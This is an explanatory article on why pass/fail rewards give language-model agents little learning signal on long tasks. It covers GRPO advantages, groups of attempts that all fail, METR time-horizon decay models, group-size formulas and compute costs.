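# Why pass/fail rewards give almost no learning signal on very long agent tasks

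## How does an agent learn from a reward that says only pass or fail?

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers now train language-model agents this way. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with software, such as a computer's command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. In the simplest version of this training, the score is a single number given at the end, 1 if the finished work passes a check and 0 if it does not. This works poorly on long tasks because an agent that hardly ever passes gives the algorithm almost no successful attempts to learn from.

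### One attempt at a long task

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a typical case, a coding agent that the company trained with the Agentica research team. Each task is a request to change the code of a real software project. The agent starts inside a copy of the project, with tools to run commands, search the files, view or edit a file, and submit. It might search for the function named in a bug report, write a short script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run the script again, find that something else has broken, and make another edit. The agent often writes about 2,000 tokens of reasoning at a hard step (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 100 to 200 at a routine step. After it submits, a program runs a selection of the project's tests on the changed code. The reward is 1 if all of them pass within five minutes, and 0 if any test fails or the time runs out.

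Developers usually hide the tests that determine pass or fail from the agent. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses repository tasks for training in which the agent reads a specification but never sees the tests for the new behaviour. The agent therefore cannot write code to fit those tests and has to work out for itself what to check.

Some of these tasks involve using software rather than repairing it. In AppWorld, an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated everyday applications, which have 457 callable functions and about a hundred fictional users. Hidden tests then check the final state of the applications. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a small open model on AppWorld, and its attempts averaged 42.5 turns and 10,979 response tokens. A second experiment, on software repair, allowed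 up to 80 turns and about 36,000 tokens.

Other projects report lengths of the same order. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens for ALFWorld, a simulated household. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the agent took 20 to 60 turns on most of the software tasks it solved. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports a mean of 52 turns and 32,212 tokens, with failed attempts longer than successful ones (34,988 tokens against 24,592). This comparison does not match attempts by task, so the failed attempts may be longer simply because their tasks were harder.

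An attempt is one complete run of this kind, from the first prompt to the final check. The technical literature calls it a rollout or a trajectory. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution that, given everything in the attempt so far, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and thereby to each possible next action. Because the agent draws its tokens at random from that distribution, the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. The success rate, *p*, is the probability that the current policy passes a given task in a single attempt.

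The length of a task is its horizon, commonly measured either by the number of steps that depend on one another or by the time a skilled person would need. Human time and machine time can differ greatly. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark that asks for complete software systems, experts estimate that some tasks would take up to 400 hours of work, while the agent gets at most 10 hours. The number of steps an agent takes on the same task can also change with training. Mehta and colleagues tested their agent on a benchmark called DeepSWE (unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name), and the median attempt fell from 150 steps before training to 98 after it. On either measure, success generally becomes rarer as the horizon grows.

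### From a score to an update

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward on a task is exactly the success rate *p*, so an algorithm that raises one raises the other. It cannot do this by tracing the result back through the test suite, the file system and forty turns of commands, because none of these is a smooth function that calculus can handle. Policy-gradient methods avoid the difficulty. They never ask how the environment works. They only sample attempts, look at the scores, and shift the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote:

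$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *J* is the expected reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to token *a* after the text *s*. The gradient after the summation sign is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that token more likely. *R* is the reward of the attempt, *b* is a baseline to compare it with, and E is an average over attempts by the current policy. The difference *R* − *b* is the advantage. The update makes every token of the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

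The choice of baseline does not change the average direction of training, as long as the baseline does not depend on which token the policy chooses. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the standard argument. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a nudge that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely. Averaged over the policy's own choices, these nudges cancel, and multiplying them all by the same baseline leaves the average at zero. A good baseline does reduce the noise in the updates. If an agent passes a task nine times in ten, subtracting the expected reward of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for another pass, so that pass changes the weights only slightly.

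The expected reward therefore makes a good baseline, but nobody knows it in advance. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons against training this second model when the policy is a language model. The second model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a predictor that is accurate at all the earlier ones. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same task *n* times and uses the average reward of those attempts, called a group, as the baseline.

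GRPO was meant for school and competition mathematics. In the original experiments a group held 64 answers, none longer than 1,024 tokens, so the agent attempts above run to something like ten or thirty times the length. The formula has carried over unchanged. For attempt *i*, with reward *r*, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group are spread.

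Suppose an agent attempts one task eight times and passes twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58, apart from rounding, so the positive and negative advantages cancel, as they do in any group. Some developers skip dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

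A pass earns a smaller advantage when more of the other attempts also pass. With four passes in eight attempts, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each fail gets −1. With six passes, each pass gets only +0.58, while the two fails get −1.73 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an advantage in GRPO measures an attempt only against other attempts at the same prompt, so a group with no passes has no differences in reward to compare.

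A group of eight attempts also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Two passes give an estimate of 0.25 for *p*, but an agent whose true success rate is 0.1 would get two or more passes in about 19% of such groups. Training copes with this by averaging over many tasks at once. Together AI's agent, for example, worked on 64 tasks in each round, with eight attempts at each, so 512 separate copies of software projects ran in parallel. After each update, the changed policy produces the next round of attempts.

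### The same advantage for every token

The formula gives every token the agent wrote in an attempt the same advantage. In the two-in-eight example, that is +1.73 for each token in a passing attempt and −0.58 for each token in a failing one. If the agent spends turns 5 to 12 on the wrong file, finds the bug at turn 30 and passes, the tokens from the wrong file get as much credit as those that found the bug. If it diagnoses the bug correctly but fails because of a typing error in the last edit, training makes the correct diagnosis less likely too. Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that GRPO, with a reward only at the end, distinguishes between attempts but not between the tokens of one attempt. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method for agents that act over several turns, likewise treats the whole attempt as one unit with one reward.

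The exception is text that the agent did not write, such as command output, file contents and error messages. The agent still uses this text to choose its next action, but Pu et al. and Together AI both mask it out of the training update, so the reward does not directly make it more or less likely.

Tokens with the same advantage don't always get the same weight in the update. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than a token in a short one. Pu and colleagues removed the per-attempt averaging and pooled all the agent's tokens, because they wanted long attempts, in which the agent makes an error and recovers from it, to keep their full weight.

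Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, but comparing attempts can still separate useful habits from irrelevant ones. If, in the group of eight, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug in both passing attempts and in three of the six failing ones, that habit gains 2 × 1.73 from the passes and loses 3 × 0.58 from the fails, a net push of about +1.73. A habit with no bearing on the result, such as listing the directory before every edit, might occur in one of the two passes and three of the six fails. It would gain 1.73 and lose about 1.73, for no net push. Real attempts are messier, since no two of them reach the same situation by the same route, and in any one group an irrelevant habit may well appear in both passes by luck. Over enough groups, the luck averages out and the useful habit still gets the larger push. The method needs many groups containing both passes and fails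 because each attempt of ten or thirty thousand tokens contributes only one yes-or-no result.

### Why developers use pass/fail checks

A pass/fail reward conveys little, and the main reason to use one is that it measures roughly what the user wants. Someone who asks for a bug fix wants the bug gone and everything else still working, and a reward of 1 for passing all the tests comes close to measuring that. Once the tests exist, a computer can also run them thousands of times a day without a human or a second model to judge the code. In Together AI's setup, testing each attempt took at most five minutes.

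A reward can instead give partial credit, usually for the fraction of tests passed. Pu and colleagues object that an attempt can pass some tests even when its whole approach is wrong, and that training then pulls the policy towards that approach. Mehta and colleagues point out that an agent can also raise its score by meeting new requirements in ways that break existing features. They still give partial credit, but only to attempts that break no existing tests. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks a single existing test scores 0. A plain pass/fail reward avoids this trade-off because it gives no partial score.

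It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Pu and colleagues retrained their AppWorld agent with the fraction of tests passed as its reward, it completed 77.7% of the test tasks, compared with 79.5% with a pass/fail reward. Each figure comes from one training run, and they call the gap suggestive rather than established. The result is weak evidence that partial credit does harm, but it does show that an agent can learn without it under their conditions, which included groups of 32 attempts.

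The usefulness of a pass/fail check also depends on the quality of its tests. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the coding model DeepCoder, found that popular datasets with flawed or missing tests often gave empty or misleading rewards and destabilised training.

Even a reliable pass/fail check discards information about how close an attempt came to passing. Mehta and colleagues examined their model's failed attempts on the DeepSWE benchmark before they trained it on tasks built by their company, Surge AI. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. A pass/fail reward would have given it 0, the same score as an attempt that never opened the right file.

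## How fast does the chance of success fall as tasks get longer?

In the simplest model, a task has *h* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *q* whatever happened before, and a single mistake spoils the result. The success rate is then

$$p=q^{h}$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right passes 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. At 500 steps it passes 0.66% of the time, or about once in 150 attempts. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right passes only 7.7% of 50-step tasks. Fifty steps is an ordinary length for the coding attempts described above.

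Small changes in *q* have large effects on long tasks. If an agent that errs at 1% of steps learns to err at 0.5%, its success rate rises only from 90% to 95% on 10-step tasks, but from 0.66% to 8.2% on 500-step tasks. A long task that looks hopeless may therefore need only a modest gain in reliability, though the agent still needs a learning signal to make that gain.

In real attempts, steps differ in difficulty. If the agent gets one unavoidable step right only 10% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 10%, however reliable it is on the other steps. Many mistakes are also harmless. An agent that breaks a function can still pass if it reruns the tests, sees the error and fixes it. So *h* should count only the points where a mistake would make the attempt fail. Nobody can count those points from a task description, but human working time is easier to measure.

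### A half-life for agents

The data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. Agents generally did worse on tasks that took people longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive isotope does:

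$$p(t)=2^{-t/T}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *T* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a two-hour half-life passes 50% of 2-hour tasks, 25% of 4-hour tasks, 6% of 8-hour tasks and 0.4% of 16-hour tasks. This is the step model with one-minute steps, and for this agent *q* is about 99.4%.

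When agents complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than people, according to METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Ord plotted his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. His model also predicts that the longest task an agent passes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it passes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought the gap was within the noise. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal statistical test.

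### Why success on long tasks falls more slowly

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard formula for lifetimes that allows the failure rate to change with time. Written in terms of the half-life, it is

$$p(t)=2^{-(t/T)^{k}}$$

If the shape parameter *k* equals 1, this is Ord's formula. If *k* is above 1, the failure rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls. At *k* = 0.6, the risk of failing in the next minute drops by about a quarter whenever the elapsed working time doubles.

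Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9. The people in METR's data had a *k* of about 0.37. Within a month, Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He put *k* at about 0.6 for most of the agents.

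With the same two-hour half-life, the formula gives these success rates:

| Shape parameter | 15-minute task | 2-hour task | 4-hour task | 8-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord's first model) | 92% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 27% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 0.6 (typical agent, per Ord) | 82% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 73% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 22% |

At *k* = 0.6, the agent passes a 16-hour task about once in 11 attempts, compared with once in 256 with a constant failure rate. But it does worse on short tasks than it would with a constant rate.

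Hamilton's comparison of short and long tasks does not show that an agent grows more reliable as it works. METR's data record whether each attempt passed, and Hamilton inferred the failure rate from that comparison. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall with task length, even if it is constant on each kind. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on 2-hour tasks and 12.5% on 16-hour tasks, a slower fall than any single half-life would produce. Ord had raised a similar possibility about the people in the data, who differed in ability. Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are so closely tied in these tasks that the data cannot separate them.

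METR's tasks are also too short to show how fast the chance of success falls on much longer ones. METR fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of passing fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. But the two can be close over the measured range and still differ greatly beyond it. For example, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 and a logistic curve can both give 50% at 2 hours and 9% at 16 hours. For a task of 128 hours, roughly three weeks of human work, that logistic curve gives about 1%, or one pass in 100 attempts, while the Weibull curve gives 0.02%, or one in about 4,500.

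### Chained problems, where success falls faster

An experiment with arithmetic suggests the opposite. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school word problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one example, a babysitter earns $10 for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. A wallet costs ten times that $10, and the buyer is $5 short. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in each letter someone writes, and the model has to calculate how many pages they write in a year. The model sees the whole chain in one prompt, and only the last answer counts.

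Before any training on chains of problems, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small open model, solved 82.8% of single problems. Its success rate fell to 35.1% on chains of two problems, 20.1% on chains of three, 6.7% on chains of four and 3.6% on chains of five. If errors were independent, those rates would have been 68.5%, 56.8%, 47% and 39%.

Their explanation is that a chain requires something that a single problem does not, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance of still being right after step *j* as

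$$s_j=p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

In this formula, *p* is the accuracy on a single problem, and σ (between 0 and 1) is the extra reliability that the model needs at that depth. They suggest that σ may shrink as chains grow, but their own figures do not show a steady decline. The success rate on two-problem chains is 42% of the rate on single problems, and each further problem leaves 57%, 33% and 53% of the previous rate. Success still falls roughly exponentially, as in the step model, with each added problem multiplying it by about 0.46 on average. Nobody could have predicted this value of *q* from the 83% accuracy on single problems.

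Part of the shortfall may arise because the chains require the model to substitute earlier answers into later problems, a step the single problems don't involve. METR's agents can also run their code, read the error message and try again, while the arithmetic model writes out its whole solution without any feedback on its mistakes. That difference could explain why success falls so much faster on the chains, although neither experiment tests this.

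### Short and long tasks after training

These figures are for models that had not been trained on the tasks. Training with pass/fail rewards does not remove the drop. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with GRPO in ALFWorld, the simulated household where an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. They sorted the tasks by the number of actions in the shortest solution.

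| Model | Up to 4 actions | 5 to 7 actions | More than 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 5.8% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, after GRPO | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 30.2% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, after GRPO | 84.1% | 79.7% | 64.7% |

Training raised the smaller model's success rate on the longest tasks from a measured zero to more than half. A measured rate of zero therefore does not rule out learning, at least when training also includes easier tasks that call for many of the same actions. Both trained models still fail far more often on the longest tasks than on the shortest.

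Length does not explain all of that gap. GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted but did not train, passed 71.4% of the short tasks, 33.7% of the middle ones and 49.8% of the long ones, so something besides length must make the middle group hard. The smaller model passed 92.9% of the long tasks when the researchers also rewarded it for intermediate milestones, so some of the gap under GRPO must come from how little the model learned from its attempts at long tasks.

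### How long is very long?

Whether a task is very long depends on the agent attempting it. A person would finish any of these household tasks in minutes, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model never completed the longest ones.

METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the human working time at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. This is *T* in the formulas above. Estimates have risen from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, around 110 minutes for o3, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's work, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A two-hour task is 30 times GPT-4's horizon and one-sixth of Opus 4.6's. With *k* = 0.6, those ratios correspond to success rates of about 0.5% and 79%. In a training run on this task, almost all of GPT-4's attempts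 would fail, while most of Opus 4.6's would pass.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker on work that calls for judgement than on coding.

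The human times are uncertain too. METR tries to have several engineers complete each task and averages their times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had too few valid completions, so METR used an expert's value instead. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on these tasks and found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems when the human time was between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. By their account, moving an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

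Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, like the tasks developers use for pass/fail training. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents inside those companies manage much shorter tasks when the work is real and messy. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks may therefore pass fewer than half of a developer's own 12-hour tasks.

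### What an average success rate hides

All these curves average over many tasks of similar length, but GRPO compares attempts at a single task, so the *p* that matters for GRPO is the success rate on that task. That rate can differ greatly from the average. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's horizon. Although its average success rate was near 50%, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

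Those tasks may not be impossible for the agent. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task would fail all six attempts 53% of the time.

The distinction matters more on tasks well beyond the horizon. The Weibull formula gave an average success rate of 9% for 16-hour tasks. If the agent passed every such task 9% of the time, 32 attempts at any one of them would include at least one pass about 95% of the time. The average would also be 9% if the agent passed a tenth of the tasks 90% of the time and the rest almost never, but then 32 attempts at any one of the rest would nearly always produce no passes.

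## Why does a group of attempts that all fail produce no update?

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task eight times and fails every time. The eight rewards are all 0, so their mean is 0 as well, and subtracting the mean from each reward leaves 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0 because the rewards do not vary. Zero divided by zero has no value, so training programs need a rule for this case. One common rule adds a tiny constant ε to the standard deviation. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write out the result for a group in which every attempt earned the same reward *c*:

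$$\hat A_i=\frac{c-c}{0+\varepsilon}=0$$

Other programs set the advantage to 0 whenever the rewards are identical, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes as standard practice. If all eight attempts pass, *c* is 1, the mean is 1, and each advantage is again 0. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because the numerator is already 0.

In the AppWorld experiment by Pu and colleagues, eight failed attempts of average length would total about 88,000 tokens. GRPO would multiply every token's contribution to the update by zero, so the agent would learn nothing from a task on which it has almost everything to learn. A group of attempts that all pass also produces no update, but little is lost because the agent can already do the task.

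Attempts in a group can fail in different ways and still produce no update. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) had the small open model Qwen2.5-7B attempt 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, eight times each. It failed 25 of the tasks on every attempt. In 10 of those groups, the eight attempts followed nearly the same sequence of actions for the first ten steps, while in the other 15 they varied more. GRPO gives every attempt in all 25 groups an advantage of zero because, as *TRCA* (2026) also points out, final results alone cannot rank attempts that all ended the same way.

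### What is left of the update

Only the part of the update that depends on the reward disappears. Many developers also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before training. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, measures how much the policy's token probabilities differ from the reference model's. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows by substitution that the KL term is all that remains of the GRPO objective in a zero-variance group. The term pulls the policy back towards the reference model and carries no information about the task. At the first update, even this term has no effect, because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

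Extra rewards can also give failed attempts different scores. When Pu and colleagues trained an agent on software repair, they gave −0.2 instead of 0 to attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch. If five of eight failed attempts submit a usable patch and three do not, the group contains two different rewards, and the update favours submitting a patch but cannot favour a better patch over a worse one.

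He, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem by accident in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions from stored conversations, with four attempts per question. An answer earned 1 if it matched the correct one exactly, and correct formatting earned up to 0.2 more. For several hundred training steps, the reward for exact matches was 0 every time. The agent still earned some reward for formatting and could learn from that, but it got no signal about how to answer the questions. Answers were capped at 512 tokens, so passes can be this rare even without a long horizon.

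Zero-variance groups can also weaken the update from the other groups. Training programs usually average over all the attempts in a batch, including those with zero advantage. If half the attempts have zero advantage, the average is half as large as it would be without them. When Zhai and Wang stopped many zero-variance groups early and left them out, the share of attempts with zero advantage fell from about 40% to 28%. The share with nonzero advantage therefore rose from about 60% to 72%, which should make the gradient 1.2 times as large. They measured a gradient 1.16 times as large.

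### How often a group contains both results

The chance of getting a usable group follows from the success rate *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. The attempts are separate draws from the same policy, so all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and all pass with probability *p*ⁿ. Any other result is a mixed group, with at least one pass and one fail. Its probability is what Pu and colleagues call signal coverage:

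$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-p^{n}-(1-p)^{n}$$

The table applies this to groups of eight. The task lengths come from Ord's first model, for an agent with a two-hour half-life and a constant failure rate.

| Task length | Success rate | All eight fail | Mixed group | Average attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 99% | 8 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
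| 16 hours | 0.4% (1 in 256) | 97% | 3% | 260 |

The last column is the group size divided by the signal coverage, a measure that *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses for training robots. On the 16-hour task, coverage is about 3.1%, so on average one group in 32 is mixed, and getting one takes about 260 attempts. A developer could easily wait longer. About 13% of the time, 64 groups in a row would include no mixed group.

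*DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. Below that range, the share of such groups falls quickly. At very low success rates it is roughly *n* times *p*, where *n* is the group size and *p* is the success rate, so halving the success rate roughly halves the number of usable groups.

Groups of eight work on longer tasks if the success rate falls more slowly with task length. With the slower decline that Ord later accepted (*k* = 0.6), the same agent passes 9% of its attempts at a 16-hour task, and 53% of its groups are mixed instead of 3%.

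The 53% figure applies only if the agent has the same success rate on every 16-hour task. In the earlier example, nearly all the passes behind the 9% average came from a tenth of the tasks. Only about 6% of the groups would then be mixed, almost all of them on tasks the agent can already do. A developer who knows only the average success rate can therefore badly overestimate how much the agent will learn.

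### The group size needed

The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen coverage τ. On a hard task, the chance that every attempt passes is negligible, which leaves 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to at least τ and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

The approximation holds because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 90% coverage the second logarithm is 2.3, so the group needs about 2.3/*p* attempts. A success rate of 25% requires 9 attempts, 6.25% requires 36, and 1 in 256 requires 589. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Explorer-Zero* that group size must grow in proportion to 1/*p* as tasks become harder.

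Under a constant failure rate, a 32-hour task would need a group of about 151,000 attempts for the same coverage. With *k* = 0.6, about 90 would be enough. Because success rates on very long tasks are uncertain, the required group could be large but practical, or impractically large.

Pu and colleagues used this formula to choose their group size for AppWorld. They ran the untrained model to estimate its success rate on the hardest tasks, then picked a size that their hardware could handle. At a success rate of 5%, moving from 8 attempts to 32 raises coverage from 34% to 81%. They call the formula a first-order guide because it relies on a success rate estimated from a small trial. On very long tasks, a small trial may not give a useful estimate. An agent that passes once in 256 attempts on average would probably need several hundred attempts to pass once or twice, and a developer who sees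 no passes in a trial can't tell whether the agent passes rarely or never.

Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but developers don't need fewer attempts in total to get a mixed group. At a pass rate of 1 in 256, it takes on average 258 attempts in groups of 4, 260 in groups of 8 and 272 in groups of 32. The first pass takes about 1/*p* attempts on average, regardless of group size.

### What a mixed group costs

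On short tasks, a few hundred attempts take little compute. The main AppWorld run by Pu and colleagues included 259,200 attempts and took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 37 seconds of one GPU's time per attempt, including training. At that rate, 260 attempts would take less than three GPU-hours.

Each attempt at a very long task also takes much longer. *KLong* (2026) reports that a full attempt at an extremely long task can take more than 12 hours. At 12 hours each, 260 attempts would take 3,120 hours of running time, or 130 days. Running them eight at a time would take 16 days. Running them all at once would take 12 hours but require 260 copies of the agent's environment. These figures assume failures take as long as successes, so they would be lower if many attempts ended early.

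All this produces only one mixed group. Together AI's training rounds each contained 64 tasks. At this success rate, filling one round with mixed groups would take about 200,000 hours of running time, or nearly 23 years, and would produce one update. Discarding the failed groups and sampling new ones would not avoid the expense, because the developer has already paid to run the discarded attempts.

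*KLong* concludes that training on complete attempts of this length is infeasible. Later in 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless trained Alibaba's Qwen models on software projects in which one attempt lasts hours, takes hundreds of interactions and processes around a million tokens (*QwenGyre*). But they gave credit for partial progress, and their largest model already scored about 52% before this training, so they did not have to rely on a success that occurs once in 256 attempts.

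They also describe a delay that grows as attempts get longer. GRPO needs every reward in a group before it can calculate any advantage, so one slow attempt holds up all the others. Over hundreds of interactions, small differences in speed add up, and some attempts finish long after the others.

### When only one attempt passes

When a group of attempts at a hard task includes a pass, it usually includes only one. At a success rate of 1 in 256, about 99% of mixed groups of eight (those with both passes and failures) contain exactly one pass. That share falls to 79% at a success rate of 1 in 16 and to 3% at 1 in 2.

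GRPO gives a lone pass a very large advantage. With *k* passes among *n* attempts, the mean reward is *k*/*n* and the standard deviation is √(*k*(*n* − *k*))/*n*. Substituting both into the formula for the advantage gives

$$\hat A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

Here *k* is the number of passes, not the shape parameter used above. When only one of *n* attempts passes, its advantage is √(*n* − 1), and each failure's is −1/√(*n* − 1). These are +2.65 and −0.38 in a group of eight, and +5.57 and −0.18 in a group of 32.

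The one pass therefore carries as much weight as all seven failures together. Actions that appear in all eight attempts cancel out, while an action that appears only in the successful attempt gets the full weight of 2.65. As a result, the update mostly reinforces whatever was unusual about that attempt, which may include a pointless search or a lucky guess as well as the step that fixed the bug. More passes on the same task would help separate the useful step from the others, but getting another would take about 256 more attempts.

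Dividing by the standard deviation gives the lone pass more weight relative to a pass in a group where half the attempts succeed. The ratio of their advantages is 1.75 (0.875 to 0.5) without the division and 2.65 with it.

Pu and colleagues point out that a lone pass makes the update noisy, though not biased, because the update's direction depends on what that one attempt happened to contain. They suspect this noise is why some developers found hard tasks harmful and removed them from training. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on the arithmetic and on one experiment with larger groups, which did not isolate the effect of lone passes.

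### How common zero-variance groups are in practice

Zero-variance groups are common in real training runs, even on tasks of moderate difficulty. Of the 100 ALFWorld groups that Zhai and Wang collected, 25 had eight failures, 14 had eight passes, and 61 had a mix. When they trained the model for 60 rounds, an average of about 40% of groups had zero variance. These were short tasks by current standards, with a limit of 30 steps per attempt.

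Pu and colleagues' logs show that on AppWorld, with groups of 32 attempts, the groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten training steps. Later, as the agent mastered its 90 training tasks, groups in which every attempt passed replaced them. The hardest tasks continued to produce mixed groups long after the easy ones had stopped. This agent had a good start, since the untrained model already completed 23% of the test tasks under the same limits on turns and tokens.

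The highest share of prompts without an update comes from training agents to call software functions. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single requests and Qwen3-4B on longer conversations. Only about 20% of the prompts produced an update in each case, even though the researchers had filtered the training data beforehand. Many of the other prompts were too easy. Once every attempt at a prompt had passed, the chance that every attempt would pass again the next time was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for conversations during most of the training.

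A high share of zero-variance groups can mean either that the agent has nothing left to learn from its tasks or that it cannot yet do them at all. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, recommends recording this share from the first step. For long tasks, it would make sense to record the all-fail and all-pass groups separately.

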